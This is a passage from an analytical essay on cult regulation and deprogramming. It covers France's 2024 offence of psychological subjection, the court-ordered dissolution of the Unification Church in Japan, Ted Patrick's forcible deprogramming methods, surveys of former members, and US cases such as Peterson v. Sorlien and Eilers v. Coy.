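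*Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024) went further. Its new article 223-15-3 of the penal code makes it a crime in itself to place or keep a person in psychological or physical subjection. The subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to impair the victim's judgement. It must also seriously damage the victim's physical or mental health, or lead the victim to do or not do something with gravely harmful results for them. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of 375,000 euros. This rises to five years and 750,000 euros if, among other things, the victim is a minor or the offender leads a group devoted to creating such subjection, and to seven years and a million euros in the worst cases.

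Supporters in the Assemblée nationale welcomed an offence that does not require fraudulent abuse, because they thought it filled a gap and would help victims get compensation. The Sénat's law committee considered that feature a flaw in the bill's design. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, found the definition clear enough to satisfy the constitution. It noted that the offence would apply well beyond cults and asked the government to specify the main cases.

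A court can apply the article without believing in irresistible techniques, because serious pressure and serious harm are enough. If a leader wore a recruit down for months until she became ill, prosecutors could charge him. If the same pressure left her healthy and content with her new values, they would need to identify a gravely harmful act. Dropping her degree might count, but she and her earlier self would disagree about whether it was a grave harm or a worldly attachment she is better off without. A French judge would have to take a side, and would presumably side with her earlier self.

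Another part of the same law deals with consent more openly. It makes it an offence to press a sick person to abandon medical treatment when doing so is plainly dangerous. There is no offence if the circumstances show that the patient decided freely and with full information, unless someone had placed or kept her in a state of subjection. The law thus treats subjection as a reason to set aside what she says she wants. That could be right in some cases, but it makes it very important to prove the subjection by evidence other than her choice.

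The change is recent, and a government report published by Vie publique describes it as the first major reform in the area since 2001. By late 2026, no conviction under the new article seems to have been widely reported, so it is not yet clear how judges will identify subjection.

### The end of the Unification Church as a legal body in Japan

Japan has acted against the church that Barker and Galanter studied, now called the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification. In July 2022 a gunman killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. According to Qazinform's *Japan court backs dissolution of Unification Church*, he said he resented his mother's large donations to the church and Abe's connection with it. That December parliament passed a law on manipulative fundraising, which among other things requires organisations to take care not to suppress a donor's free will.

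In October 2023 Japan's education ministry asked a court to dissolve the Unification Church as a religious corporation. ABC News' *A Japanese court orders the dissolution of the Unification Church, report says* reports that the request cited manipulative fundraising and recruitment tactics that sowed fear among followers. The courts concentrated on the money, and the Tokyo District Court ordered the dissolution in March 2025 after finding that the church had taken about 20.4 billion yen from its victims over some 40 years. The church replied that about 18.6 billion yen of this came from settlements and that the court had inflated its illegal acts. It also promised there would be no more misconduct, according to The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026).

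The Tokyo High Court upheld the order on 4 March 2026, and it took effect at once. The Japan News' *Former Unification Church Files Special Appeal to Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the court relied on a smaller sum, 7.4 billion yen in damage to at least 506 people between 1973 and 2016. That is nearly 15 million yen each on average. On 22 June all four justices of a Supreme Court bench rejected the church's last appeal. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* notes that this was the first such order the court had finalized over civil wrongs. The two earlier dissolutions of religious groups followed crimes. One of those groups was Aum Shinrikyo, dissolved after its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

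These rulings rest on members' unlawful solicitation of donations, on a large scale and for a long time. None depends on a finding that anyone's faith was involuntary. Followers may still meet and worship in a private association. *La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon* reports the Supreme Court's view that the order affects religious activity only indirectly. Introvigne disagrees. In *Japan's Supreme Court Confirms the Dissolution of the Unification Church*, he calls the decision thinly reasoned and dependent on a new reading of the statute.

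By late November 2026, 411 people had filed claims in the liquidation, with nearly six months left to file, according to *報告書（第７回）*, the liquidator's seventh report to the court (Ito, 2026). The liquidator had engaged about 400 lawyers to interview every claimant. The corporation had stopped its religious activities and ended more than 90% of its leases, and all but a few of its roughly 30 remaining employees were to lose their jobs on 10 December.

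The church surveyed its members between July and October and received 13,213 answers. The Sekai Nippo, a newspaper close to the church, reported in *居場所失い苦痛拭えず、家庭連合会長が被害報告* (2026) that 84.7 per cent of respondents described at least some mental distress. People who were suffering had the most reason to reply, and the church has an interest in the result, so the figure is weak evidence about members in general. But an indirect effect need not be small. Snow and Phillips thought that daily contact with other believers kept converts committed, so a state that closes the places where believers meet may change what some of them believe, even though its courts never ruled on their beliefs.

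## What did deprogrammers do, and how do former members judge their time in a group?

Parents in the United States were paying people to separate Unification Church members from one another by force half a century before Japanese courts dissolved the church as a legal body. The idea made some sense, because if daily contact with other believers keeps converts committed, a week in a motel room with only critics might undo that commitment.

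### Ted Patrick's method

In 1971 the Children of God, a communal Christian movement, tried to recruit the son and nephew of Ted Patrick, who handled community relations for Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Other parents were bringing Patrick similar complaints. He pretended to join the movement to see how it worked, concluded that it was "programming" people, and coined the word "deprogramming" for reversing this. He had left school in the tenth grade and had no training in psychology, but by 1980 he claimed to have handled more than 2,000 cases and had trained many of the other deprogrammers.

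Patrick theorized that recruiters hypnotized people on the spot with brain waves that came out of their eyes and fingertips, but his method did not depend on this theory. He or his helpers seized the member, often with the parents present, and drove to a guarded house or motel. There Patrick attacked the group and its leader, pointed to the relatives' distress, and told the member that nobody would let him go until he gave in. This could last for days or weeks. Much of the talk consisted of questions. "I shoot them the right questions, and they get frustrated when they can't answer," Patrick explained. When a question had an effect, he kept going back to it.

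Sylvia Buford, who assisted him in many cases, divided the process into five stages:

1. The deprogrammer discredits the group's leader.
2. He points out contradictions between what the group teaches and what it does, for example by asking how the leader can preach love when he exploits people.
3. The member reaches a breaking point and starts to listen.
4. The member begins to voice complaints of his own about the group.
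5. The member identifies with the deprogrammers and comes to think of himself as an opponent of the group.

According to Buford, a member who goes home at the fourth stage, still fond of his friends in the group, has not finished deprogramming until he adopts a particular judgment of his time there. This is important when researchers later ask deprogrammed people what they think of their old groups.

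The sociologist Kim interviewed 17 deprogrammed people for a 1979 study and thought the process matched the three steps that Schein had found in Chinese prisons. Captivity and argument loosened the member's outlook, the deprogrammers supplied a new one, and other people then confirmed it. This last step often took place in a "rehab" house, where the former member spent some weeks with others who had just been deprogrammed. Deprogrammers rejected the comparison and said they only refuted beliefs and didn't replace them. One of them, Curt Miller, said he didn't believe in vegetarianism but wasn't trying to make anyone eat meat. That seems fair for diet and theology, but deprogrammers usually did want the member to adopt one new belief, that the group had controlled his mind.

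It is hard to say how brutal the typical deprogramming was. Carol Giambalvo, who worked for the main American parents' organization in the 1980s, acknowledged beatings, handcuffs and rape, though she thought they occurred in a minority of cases. Kent and Szimhart (2002), in *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, complain that sociologists described the worst cases as if they were typical. Stephen Kent, a sociologist, and Joseph Szimhart, a former deprogrammer, had reason to look for gentler examples, but they did find one in the five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member whom the psychologist Steve Dubrow-Eichel calls Ken. Dubrow-Eichel observed a brief moment of coercion at the start and none afterwards, and he was surprised by how rarely the deprogrammers confronted Ken.

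Some of the evidence of brutality was forged. In 1976 and 1977 a nine-page manual, dedicated to Patrick, circulated in several countries. Its instructions to deprogrammers included withholding food and sleep, stripping their captives and having sex with them. According to Kent and Szimhart, a Canadian reporter linked the manual to the Church of Scientology, and documents that the FBI seized from the church in 1977 strengthened the link. Before then, the American Civil Liberties Union had received it as a factual account, and at least two academic critics of deprogramming had accepted it as genuine. Nobody has counted how many deprogrammings were violent, but even the gentle ones generally began with holding an adult without their consent.

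### Freeing a captured mind

Like the leaders of the parents' organizations, deprogrammers believed that members no longer controlled their own minds, so seizing them did not violate their religious freedom. Kent and Szimhart report that some supporters went further, arguing that holding members until they could think for themselves again restored that freedom.

This argument is reasonable if its premise is true. Nurses restrain delirious patients who try to pull out their drips, and hardly anyone objects. But it is hard to know whether the premise is true of a particular person. Deprogrammers worked for the relatives and had usually accepted the diagnosis before they met the member. By their reasoning, nothing she did during the deprogramming could count as evidence that she had been thinking for herself.

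Deprogramming was also used on people outside religious groups. Susan Wirth, the teacher whose mother disliked her far-left politics, was 35 and living in San Francisco in 1980. She belonged to a group that opposed the death penalty and another that supported a black political movement. Her parents paid $27,000 to have four people push her into a van. Her captors reportedly gagged her, denied her food and water, and kept her handcuffed to a bed for two weeks. Afterwards, she returned to her causes and spoke out against deprogramming.

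In October 1981 two men seized Stephanie Riethmiller near her flat in Cincinnati because her parents objected to her relationship with a woman. Patrick had referred the parents to the two men. She testified that during a week in a cabin in Alabama, one captor harangued her about the evils of homosexuality and another sexually assaulted her, though he was acquitted of the sexual assault charges. *Psychologically Kidnapped!*, an article on such "secular" cases, argues that much of the opposition to brainwashing came from fear of change in the traditional family, which fits Riethmiller's case better than Wirth's.

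In 1990 an Amish man hired Patrick to bring back his wife, Elma Miller, who had left for a more liberal sect. Patrick was then working for the stricter and more closed community. If leaving the Amish can be a sign of mind control and so can joining the Hare Krishnas, the diagnosis seems to depend mainly on who hires the deprogrammer.

These cases show that deprogrammers had no reliable way of telling when a group had damaged its members' judgement, which the justification for deprogramming requires. Deprogrammers gave a woman in love with another woman much the same treatment as the followers of a guru. The cases don't rule out that some groups do damage their members' judgement.

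### How often did it work?

Deprogrammers claimed success in 75 to 85 per cent of cases. Independent counts give lower rates, and all of them cover few cases. In 1982 Michael Langone printed a questionnaire in a newspaper that went to about 1,500 parents of members, and 94 replied. They reported 62 forcible deprogrammings, which took eight and a half days on average. Thirty-nine people left their groups and 23 went back, although six of those left later. In a separate tally in Montreal, 8 of 23 deprogrammed people had returned to their groups. Roughly a third of forcible deprogrammings therefore seem to have failed, at least at first.

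Langone pointed out that parents facing a lawsuit were probably more eager to reply, so the failure rate he reported may be somewhat too high. But these parents read an anti-cult newspaper, and some whose children had gone back for good may have lost interest in it, which would make the rate too low.

The sociologist David Bromley made what may be the only systematic study of how deprogramming affected one group. In 1988 he concluded that deprogramming "certainly had an impact" on the Unification Church from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. But many members left that church without help. About half of the London converts Barker studied had left within two years. James Beckford, another British sociologist, estimated that about three quarters of British recruits left within a year, though the two may have counted recruits differently. Barker, quoted in *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse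 Each Other of Bad Faith*, said that such groups are worse than other social groups at keeping their members.

Deprogrammers got nearly two thirds of the members they worked with to leave in little more than a week. If half of a group's members leave by themselves over two years at a steady rate, fewer than one in a hundred leave in any particular week, so deprogramming surely made most of those who left leave sooner. Critics sometimes say that more members leave by themselves than through deprogramming, but this compares departures over a year or two with departures over about a week.

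It is much less clear how many of those people would have stayed for good. If half would have left within two years anyway, force made a lasting difference to far fewer than 39 of the 62. But the former members in Langone's survey had spent an average of more than two years in their groups, so many had already outlasted the period when newcomers tend to drop out. Some parents may also have arranged the abduction when their son or daughter was about to leave. Without a comparison group of similar members who weren't abducted, we can't quantify the lasting effect.

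After deprogramming failed, several parents reported that their relationship with the child had got much worse, and one said that the group had treated her son as a hero when he came back. In *A Diagnostic that America Does Not Need*, published by a church-affiliated institution, a Unification Church member recalls that a counsellor visited her where she was held captive and suggested a game in which they swapped roles. She played the deprogrammer and already knew all the arguments. He left the next morning and told her mother that he could do nothing.

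### The move to exit counselling

By the late 1970s some deprogrammers were finding that they could persuade members just as often without force. Bromley reported this for the Unification Church and added that failed attempts did less damage to the family when no force was used. Using force also risked lawsuits and criminal charges, and several former deprogrammers were training for mental health careers that a kidnapping could have ended. Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who had taken part in deprogrammings, was teaching non-coercive methods by 1983. In 1988 the Cult Awareness Network, the main American parents' organization, barred its officers, board members and paid staff from taking part in involuntary deprogrammings. Szimhart, who gave up forcible cases in 1991, estimates that he worked on more than 300 cases from 1986 onwards and that perhaps fewer than a tenth involved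 force.

Exit counselling, which replaced deprogramming, is a meeting meant to persuade a member to leave a group. The member is free to walk out of the meeting. In Kent and Szimhart's account, a relative contacts a counsellor, who first teaches the family about the group and about techniques of influence. If the group is obscure, the counsellor studies it. The intervention goes ahead only if the family can persuade the member to agree to a meeting. There, the counsellor and often a former member go through information that the group may have withheld. Some people go to a residential centre afterwards. In 2002, each counsellor cost 500 to 750 dollars a day.

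Exit counselling was not always clearly distinct from deprogramming. Some meetings took place in remote cabins, where a member who wanted to leave faced a long walk through the woods. Others came as a surprise to the member. Victor Paul Wierwille, who led a Christian group called The Way International, warned his followers in 1983 that parents would now trick them into talking to deprogrammers, and called this "mental terrorism". That term is far too strong for a conversation someone is free to end, but his complaint about trickery had merit.

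Exit counsellors no longer held people against their will. But according to Kent and Szimhart, most still explained their results in terms of mind control or thought reform, as deprogrammers had.

### What people say after leaving by themselves

The best-known study of members who left voluntarily and without help is by the sociologist Stuart Wright. In 1984 he published interviews with 45 former members of the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God, whom he had found through posters and newspaper advertisements at universities in the north-eastern United States. When asked how they felt about their time in the group, 67 per cent chose "wiser for the experience", 9 per cent "duped/brainwashed" and 7 per cent "angry". Many still spoke warmly of the friendships they had made.

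Wright concluded that 91 per cent had felt their participation was entirely voluntary. That figure includes everyone except the 9 per cent who chose "duped/brainwashed", and it may be too high. Someone could think that recruiters deceived them and still choose "wiser" as the best single description of how they felt. Wright himself noted that for a few people "wiser" meant that they had salvaged something from a mistake. Even so, if most respondents had believed that the group controlled their minds, more of them would probably have chosen "duped/brainwashed".

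All 45 former members had left voluntarily, so Wright's percentages can't by themselves show that deprogrammed people judge their time in a group differently. Other researchers did compare deprogrammed people with those who left voluntarily. Galanter's *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983) studied 66 people who had left the Unification Church. After an average of 3.8 years, most remained notably loyal to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed held more negative views and had reached Buford's fifth stage, having themselves coerced other members into leaving.

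In a survey of former members of the same church, published in 1981, Trudy Solomon found that those who had contact with the anti-cult movement were more hostile toward the church. She thought that former members came to judge their past by the movement's standards, whether they had sought it out or met it through deprogrammers. James Lewis reached a similar view in 1986 after comparing people who had left various controversial groups in different ways. Those who had been deprogrammed said far more often than those who had left on their own that they had been brainwashed, and Lewis suggested that they had learned to say so during and after the deprogramming.

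People who left unaided also suffered. Twenty-three of Galanter's 66 people reported serious emotional problems afterwards. Beckford interviewed 26 former members, mostly in Britain, and found that those who had left by themselves were more ambivalent than hostile. But many of them also described shame, confusion and nightmares, and sleeping more than twelve hours a night for several nights running was not unusual. Deprogramming therefore can't cause all the distress that former members report, and it may have more to do with how they explain that distress.

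### Does the way out shape the verdict?

The simplest reading of these studies is that deprogrammers taught people to say they had been brainwashed. But members were not assigned to deprogramming at random, and the people whom parents chose to abduct may have differed from the start. Parents pay thousands of dollars and risk prison when they are badly frightened, and the groups that frightened them most may also have been the most deceptive or controlling. If so, deprogrammed people would have had more to complain about.

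Galanter's study helps because everyone in it had left the same church, and the difference remained. It does not settle the matter, because the Unification Church varied from place to place. Recruiters near San Francisco hid the church's name from some recruits, who might reasonably feel more duped than people who joined in London.

The length and depth of people's involvement could also matter. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), the psychiatric researchers Ungerleider and Wellisch tested 50 current and former members. They compared members who feared deprogramming, those who had gone back after it, those who had left because of it and those who had left without it. The four sets differed significantly in how long they had spent in the group and in whether their parents were still married. Some of the apparent effect of deprogramming could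 therefore come from differences that existed before it. None of the 50 showed signs of mental illness in the legal sense, which counts against the claim that members had lost their minds.

Surveys of former members also leave out the people who went back to their groups after deprogramming. Of the 62 people in Langone's parent survey whom deprogrammers had seized, 17 were still in their groups when their parents replied. These people would hardly have said that their group had brainwashed them. Deprogramming often succeeded with those who did leave by convincing them that they had been brainwashed. Some of the agreement among deprogrammed people therefore comes from counting only those who had been convinced.

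Solomon's explanation faces a different objection. People who are already bitter about a group may seek out the anti-cult movement for company, so the contact could be a result of their views rather than the cause. This objection is strong for former members who found the movement themselves, but weaker for deprogrammed people, who first met the movement when deprogrammers confined them. They could decide later whether to keep in touch, but most had not been bitter about the group shortly before they were confined.

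People might also need the brainwashing account more after a deprogramming than after leaving alone. Someone who leaves alone has usually been collecting reasons for months, and can say that she believed something and then stopped. Wright's interviewees mentioned a close relationship that the group would not allow, a world that failed to change, and leaders who did not live by their own teaching. Someone who is deprogrammed can go from commitment to renouncing everything in about a week. He then has to explain how he could have been so devoted to something he now thinks worthless, and his captors offer him the brainwashing account, which also relieves him of blame.

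How people left a group probably does affect how they judge it, although nobody can say by how much. Much of the early public evidence about cults came from people whom deprogrammers had got out, and those accounts alone would give a badly skewed idea of what most former members think. Surveys differ widely in how many of their respondents had been deprogrammed. More than two thirds of the roughly 400 former members in a 1982 survey by the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman had gone through deprogramming. In a later survey of 308 former members, which Langone describes in *Questionnaire Study: Preliminary Report*, only 13 per cent had left through involuntary deprogramming, and 60 per cent had left without formal help.

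The milder verdict of people who left on their own isn't necessarily the true one, because they also have reasons to tell the story they tell. It is more comfortable to think you became wiser than to think you were fooled, and someone who still has friends in the group may not want to call them manipulators. Greil and Rudy's advice to trust converts more about events than about motives would help with both these people and those who were deprogrammed. Researchers could ask when the recruiter first named the church, how much people slept and whether anyone read their letters. If the deprogrammed and those who left on their own agreed on these facts and differed only over the word "brainwashed", then how they left would have changed their interpretation of what happened, and researchers could still rely on their testimony about the facts.

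### People who are grateful for deprogramming

Many people whom deprogrammers held against their will have said they are glad of it. Of the 54 parents who answered Langone's question about harm, only 7 thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving the child in the group would have. Margaret Singer heard from former members themselves in the discussion groups she ran in the 1970s. Many told her they were grateful, and some said they had been hoping for a deprogramming. They had wanted to leave but felt unable to, because they felt guilty about deserting their companions and feared what the group would do to them. Ken, the Hare Krishna member in Dubrow-Eichel's study, said something similar at one point.

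A former member's report that she had secretly wished for someone to take her away is a better argument for deprogramming than gratitude alone. If she did wish for it, the deprogrammer acted on a wish she held before the change, and she could say that he removed an obstacle to acting on her own values rather than imposing his. But we learn of the wish only afterwards. Converts redescribe their earlier lives to fit their new outlook, and there's no reason to think deprogrammed people are different. Someone who has learned to see her group as a prison may come to remember wanting to escape, whether or not she did. Most of Singer's clients had gone through deprogramming, either to get them out or just after they had left, so their accounts could have been affected in this way.

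Beckford's interviews suggest that some of these memories are accurate. Most of the people he met who had left by themselves described doubts they had long pushed aside, and no deprogrammer had influenced their accounts. If hidden doubts were common among those who eventually left, some members whom deprogrammers seized must have had them too. Ken's deprogrammers sensed doubts in him quite early, which may be why they needed so little confrontation.

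Grateful former members could also point to how quickly they recovered. In Conway and Siegelman's survey, people who had been deprogrammed reported needing 14 months on average to return to normal life, against 24 months for those who had not, and fewer than half as many lasting problems. Parents took this as scientific proof that deprogramming worked. But Kent and Szimhart note that only about 40 per cent had been abducted, so the figures can't show that force caused the faster recovery. Deprogrammed people often had weeks of company and explanation in a rehab house afterwards, while those who left alone might have had nobody to talk to. The survey also again left out everyone who had returned to a group.

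Some former members accepted the result of deprogramming but objected to the method. Christianity Today's *Current Religious Thought: New Directions on Cult Scene* reports that deprogrammed people had become critics of the practice, although many acknowledged that it had worked. Others were grateful. Whether their gratitude can justify what happened to them is a separate question, but their account bears on whether force was needed. The leavers Beckford describes often left on the spur of the moment, after a chance conversation, a bout of homesickness or an afternoon of unusual freedom. If members with hidden doubts can leave over something so small, many of those who were glad to be rescued might have left after an honest, voluntary talk with someone they trusted.

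## Is forcible deprogramming lawful?

Seizing an adult and holding her in a guarded house is normally a crime and grounds for a lawsuit. Some American parents who hired deprogrammers tried to avoid liability by first asking a judge for legal custody of their adult child. Others went ahead without permission and, if the case went to court, argued that they had been justified or that their child had eventually agreed.

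### Custody of adult converts

A conservatorship, which some states call a guardianship, is a court order that puts one adult in charge of another who cannot manage alone, such as someone with dementia. In the 1970s some parents sought temporary conservatorships over their adult children in new religious movements so that they could lawfully take them to deprogrammers. The leading case is *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), decided by the California Court of Appeal. It began when a San Francisco judge gave parents temporary custody of five adult members of the Unification Church.

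The parents relied on a clause in the state's probate code about people "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". Their psychiatrist had spent about 75 minutes with each of the five. He reported child-like smiles, short attention spans and a poor knowledge of current events, and attributed these to coercive persuasion. But he found no standard mental disorder in Barbara Underwood, who had belonged to the church for four years. Experts on the other side tested the five and found them healthy. After more than two weeks of evidence, the judge sided with the parents and said he had been influenced by the love he could see between parent and child.

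The appeal court set the orders aside for three reasons. First, the clause was too vague. A court can measure a loss of property, so the clause might work in those cases, but television and clever salesmanship regularly expose everyone to artful and designing people. Second, nobody had shown that the members were unable to feed, clothe or house themselves. California allowed harmless adults to be confined for treatment against their will only if they were disabled to that degree, and the court thought that accepting less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control". Third, the orders violated religious freedom, because a judge who asks whether faith or coercive persuasion has changed a convert's life is questioning the faith.

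The third reason goes too far as stated. A court can ask how someone came to hold a belief without asking whether the belief is true, just as it can ask whether a nurse bullied a dying man into changing his will without deciding who deserved the inheritance. But the evidence in this case shows why the judges were worried. Underwood's father complained that she had become child-like in her acceptance of one system of beliefs and had lost interest in nearly everything else, which could also be said of many novices in a convent.

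During the case, Underwood and two of the others changed sides and signed papers accepting their parents' custody. The court dismissed those three petitions and ruled for the two petitioners who still objected. The three's later approval ended their own cases but did not make the original orders lawful.

Some supporters of custody orders turned to legislatures. New York's legislature passed a bill in 1980 that would have let courts appoint temporary guardians for members of such groups, and a revised version in 1981. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both. The 1981 bill would have applied to people whose judgement had suffered and who had changed suddenly and radically after joining a group that recruited by deception. Mentioning deception was an improvement on the California clause, because a court can establish whether a recruiter lied, but the bill would have taken away the liberty of the recruit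 who had been deceived.

### Delgado's argument about consent

Richard Delgado, an American law professor, offered the most careful legal argument for intervening, mainly in articles of 1977 and 1982. He borrowed the idea of informed consent from medicine, where a patient's agreement to an operation counts only if she knows what it involves and is fit to decide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

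1. A person consents to joining a group only if she has, at the same time, knowledge of what she is joining and the capacity to judge it.
2. When recruiters first approach her she has the capacity, but they conceal who they are and what membership demands.
3. They reveal these things only in stages, while isolation, fatigue and constant company wear down her capacity.
4. By the time she has the knowledge, she no longer has the capacity.
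5. So she never has both together, and she never consents.

The argument requires only a moderate loss of judgement at the right moment, not an irresistible technique. It also explains why a member's insistence that she is happy might not settle the matter. Delgado considered several remedies, and in 1982 he proposed requiring missionaries to obtain informed consent before trying to convert anyone.

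Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony, both critics of brainwashing theories, attacked the second and third premises. They thought Delgado had generalized from the Unification Church's deceptive recruiting in northern California. This objection is clearly right for many groups. For example, the Hare Krishnas' chanting, shaved heads and orange robes show a newcomer, at least roughly, what sort of group it is.

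On the third premise, Robbins and Anthony argued that medical language disguised a dispute about religion. If a doctor calls devotion a symptom, a court can appear to be treating an illness when it is suppressing an unpopular faith. The psychiatrist's report in the California case is open to this criticism because he counted the members' lack of concern for personal goals as a sign of damage. A recruit's capacity may still be impaired, however. Someone who has barely slept for a week may well judge badly, and a doctor could say so without mentioning her religious beliefs.

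The legal writer Robert Shapiro disputed the inference that a deceived convert has not consented. Suppose a missionary advertises a self-improvement course that is really meant to convert people. Shapiro thought the lie does not affect the status of the convert's belief if she later learns the truth and can still adopt the belief as her own. This seems right in general, since people do the same with friendships and marriages that began with a lie. But Delgado's central claim is that by then the convert can no longer do so. So they disagreed more about the condition recruits are in when they learn the truth than about what consent requires.

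There is also a gap between the fourth premise and the conclusion. Knowledge and capacity come in degrees, so one could rise while the other falls and still leave the recruit with enough of both. A woman who learns the group's name on the third day, tired but able to argue, may have had an adequate chance to decide. The high drop-out rates from Unification workshops suggest that many guests kept this ability for some time. Delgado's argument therefore works only for recruits whose hosts lied for long enough and tired them out enough, and somebody would have to prove this in each case.

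### An assent that defeats the captive's claim

Susan Jungclaus Peterson was a 21-year-old student in Minnesota who had joined The Way, a Christian group. In May 1976 her father picked her up at the end of term. Instead of taking her home, he drove her to a house in Minneapolis, where the deprogrammer Kathy Mills was waiting. Her father took her to a basement bedroom against her will. She lay curled up, crying, with her fingers in her ears. She later testified that Mills had told her papers were ready to commit her to a state hospital if she kept refusing to cooperate.

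By the third day she was friendly and talkative. She then went roller-skating, played softball within sight of two police officers, and flew to Ohio with a former member of a group. There she went for walks alone and assured an FBI agent that she was safe. She spoke by phone every day with her fiancé, who was still in The Way and begged her to return. On the sixteenth day her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, walked outside and waved down a police car. She soon returned to The Way and sued for false imprisonment.

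She lost that claim before a jury and again in the Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980). The reasoning about the last 13 days is ordinary. A person who knows she can safely leave is not imprisoned, and she had passed through two airports full of guards. The first three days are much harder to excuse, because her father admitted that she had not gone to the basement willingly. The majority argued that the group's conditioning might have impaired her will before the deprogramming, that she regained her capacity to consent only after those three days, and that her behavior from then on showed she agreed to the whole deprogramming. They called her "subsequent affirmation" of the defendants' actions "dispositive", meaning that it decided the question.

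The court then stated a general rule that made later approval a defence. Parents or their agents are not liable for false imprisonment if they are convinced that their adult child's judgement is impaired, they reasonably believe that the group is a cult, and the child "at some juncture assents". The court added that it did not endorse self-help as a preferred course, and it left in place the jury's award of $10,000 in punitive damages against Mills and the owner of the house for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

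Peterson's assent was better evidence than most captives can provide, because for nearly two weeks she had plenty of chances to leave and did not take them. It is quite likely that she really was glad for a while, but the last record of her view is the lawsuit. The majority had to explain why her view during those two weeks should prevail over what she thought before and after. They reasoned that the group had impaired her judgement, relying mostly on writers such as Delgado and on evidence that, on appeal, they had to read in the defendants' favour.

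Justice Rosalie Wahl, dissenting in part, objected that consent is not retroactive. She cited a Michigan attempted-kidnapping case in which the court refused to let a victim's later consent excuse what the defendant had already done. In her view, parents are free to argue with their adult children, but if they use force, they take the risk that it will fail and that the child will sue. Justice James Otis added that the majority had given no test for impaired judgement beyond zeal for an unorthodox doctrine. He also thought a captive might assent out of exhaustion, or only for long enough to recover her composure.

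Wahl and Otis were right about the first three days. The majority's rule makes the lawfulness of locking someone in a basement depend on whether it works, so a deprogrammer who meets resistance has a reason to keep going. The rule also treats religious groups and deprogrammers unequally. The majority thought that isolation, pressure from a united group and a threat of worse to come could invalidate a recruit's consent to a religion, but it accepted the recruit's consent when deprogrammers used the same methods. If The Way had shut her in a basement for three days and she had then cooperated happily, no court would have treated her cooperation as a waiver of her claim.

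### The captive who pretended

A federal court in the same state soon had to apply the rule to a man who had only pretended to assent. In August 1982, relatives and hired deprogrammers seized William Eilers, who was 24 and on crutches, and his pregnant wife Sandy, 22, outside a clinic in Winona. The couple belonged to the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ, a small, authoritarian fellowship. The captors held William on the top floor of a dormitory, where they had boarded up the windows, and kept him handcuffed to a bed for at least the first two days. After fighting them for several days, he appeared to accept the deprogramming. Then, as they were driving him to Iowa for more of it, he jumped from the car and shouted for help.

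In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), the deprogrammers cited Peterson's case and said that Eilers had consented by the fourth day. Judge Harry MacLaughlin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this without sending the question to a jury. He reasoned that many people in Eilers's position would pretend to agree, out of fear or to get away. Unlike Peterson, Eilers had never been able to leave. The judge did not have to decide what would follow if a captive behind boarded windows sincerely changed his mind, and as a federal judge applying Minnesota law he could not overrule the state's highest court. But his ruling made it much harder to use assent as a defence when captors controlled the exits.

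They also pleaded necessity, the defence that had won Ted Patrick an acquittal in Kathy Crampton's case. They said that Eilers might have killed himself, and pointed to a letter about demons that he had written two months earlier. MacLaughlin was willing to assume that the danger was real, but the defence lets a person hold someone only for as long as it takes to reach the proper authorities, and only by the least restrictive means available. The captors had five business days to call the police or a psychiatrist, or to start commitment proceedings, and tried none of these. As they knew when they seized Eilers, the relatives had asked officials in Wisconsin about commitment a few weeks before, and a psychiatric social worker had interviewed him and found him no danger to anyone.

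Sandy Eilers stayed with the deprogrammers, never went back to the group, and later divorced her husband and obtained sole custody of their son. The same people had seized the couple on the same afternoon, but husband and wife came to opposite judgments about it. A law meant to guide people before they act can't make legality depend on later approval. If it did, the abduction would have been unlawful in his case and excusable in hers, and nobody could have known at the time which it would be.

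Captives feign assent often enough to cause a practical problem for any rule that treats assent as a defence. Crampton said she had only gone along with her deprogramming, and a third captive, Jason Scott, also escaped by feigning assent. Under such a rule, captives have a reason to feign assent so they can escape, and captors have a reason to press for it so they can defend themselves in court. Assent is therefore weaker evidence that the captive really agreed.

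### Civil-rights claims and the end of the Cult Awareness Network

Besides suing for false imprisonment under state law, former captives used a federal statute from the years after the Civil War, which lets people sue private conspirators who set out to deny a class of persons the equal protection of the laws. They had to prove hostility to the class, and deprogrammers answered that they had acted out of concern for one person. A federal judge in Rhode Island accepted that answer in 1978. But in Ward v. Connor (1981), brought by the Unification Church member Thomas Ward, a federal appeal court held that members of the church were a protected class and allowed the claim to proceed. MacLaughlin followed that view and left the jury to decide whether Eilers's captors had acted out of hostility or concern. A mother who hates a church because it has taken her son may be acting from both.

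Jason Scott's lawsuit did the most damage to deprogramming as a business. His mother, Kathy Tonkin, wanted to get three sons out of a Pentecostal congregation called the Life Tabernacle Church. A community hotline sent her to Shirley Landa, a local volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network, who referred her to the deprogrammer Rick Ross. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals, Ross succeeded with the two younger boys, who were minors. Landa warned Tonkin that deprogramming Jason, who was 18, posed legal problems, but told her that abducting him was the only way. Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay* reports that three men handcuffed Jason, taped his mouth and drove him for more than two hours to a rented beach house. After five days he pretended to give in, and escaped.

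A criminal jury acquitted Ross. In the civil case, which Scott brought with the help of a Scientology lawyer, a jury awarded him about $4.8 million in September 1995. Christianity Today reported that the deprogrammers owed about $3.5 million of this. The network owed $87,500 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, and it went bankrupt. Scott later fell out with his lawyer and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's professional services. The settlement doesn't show that Scott had come to approve of the abduction.

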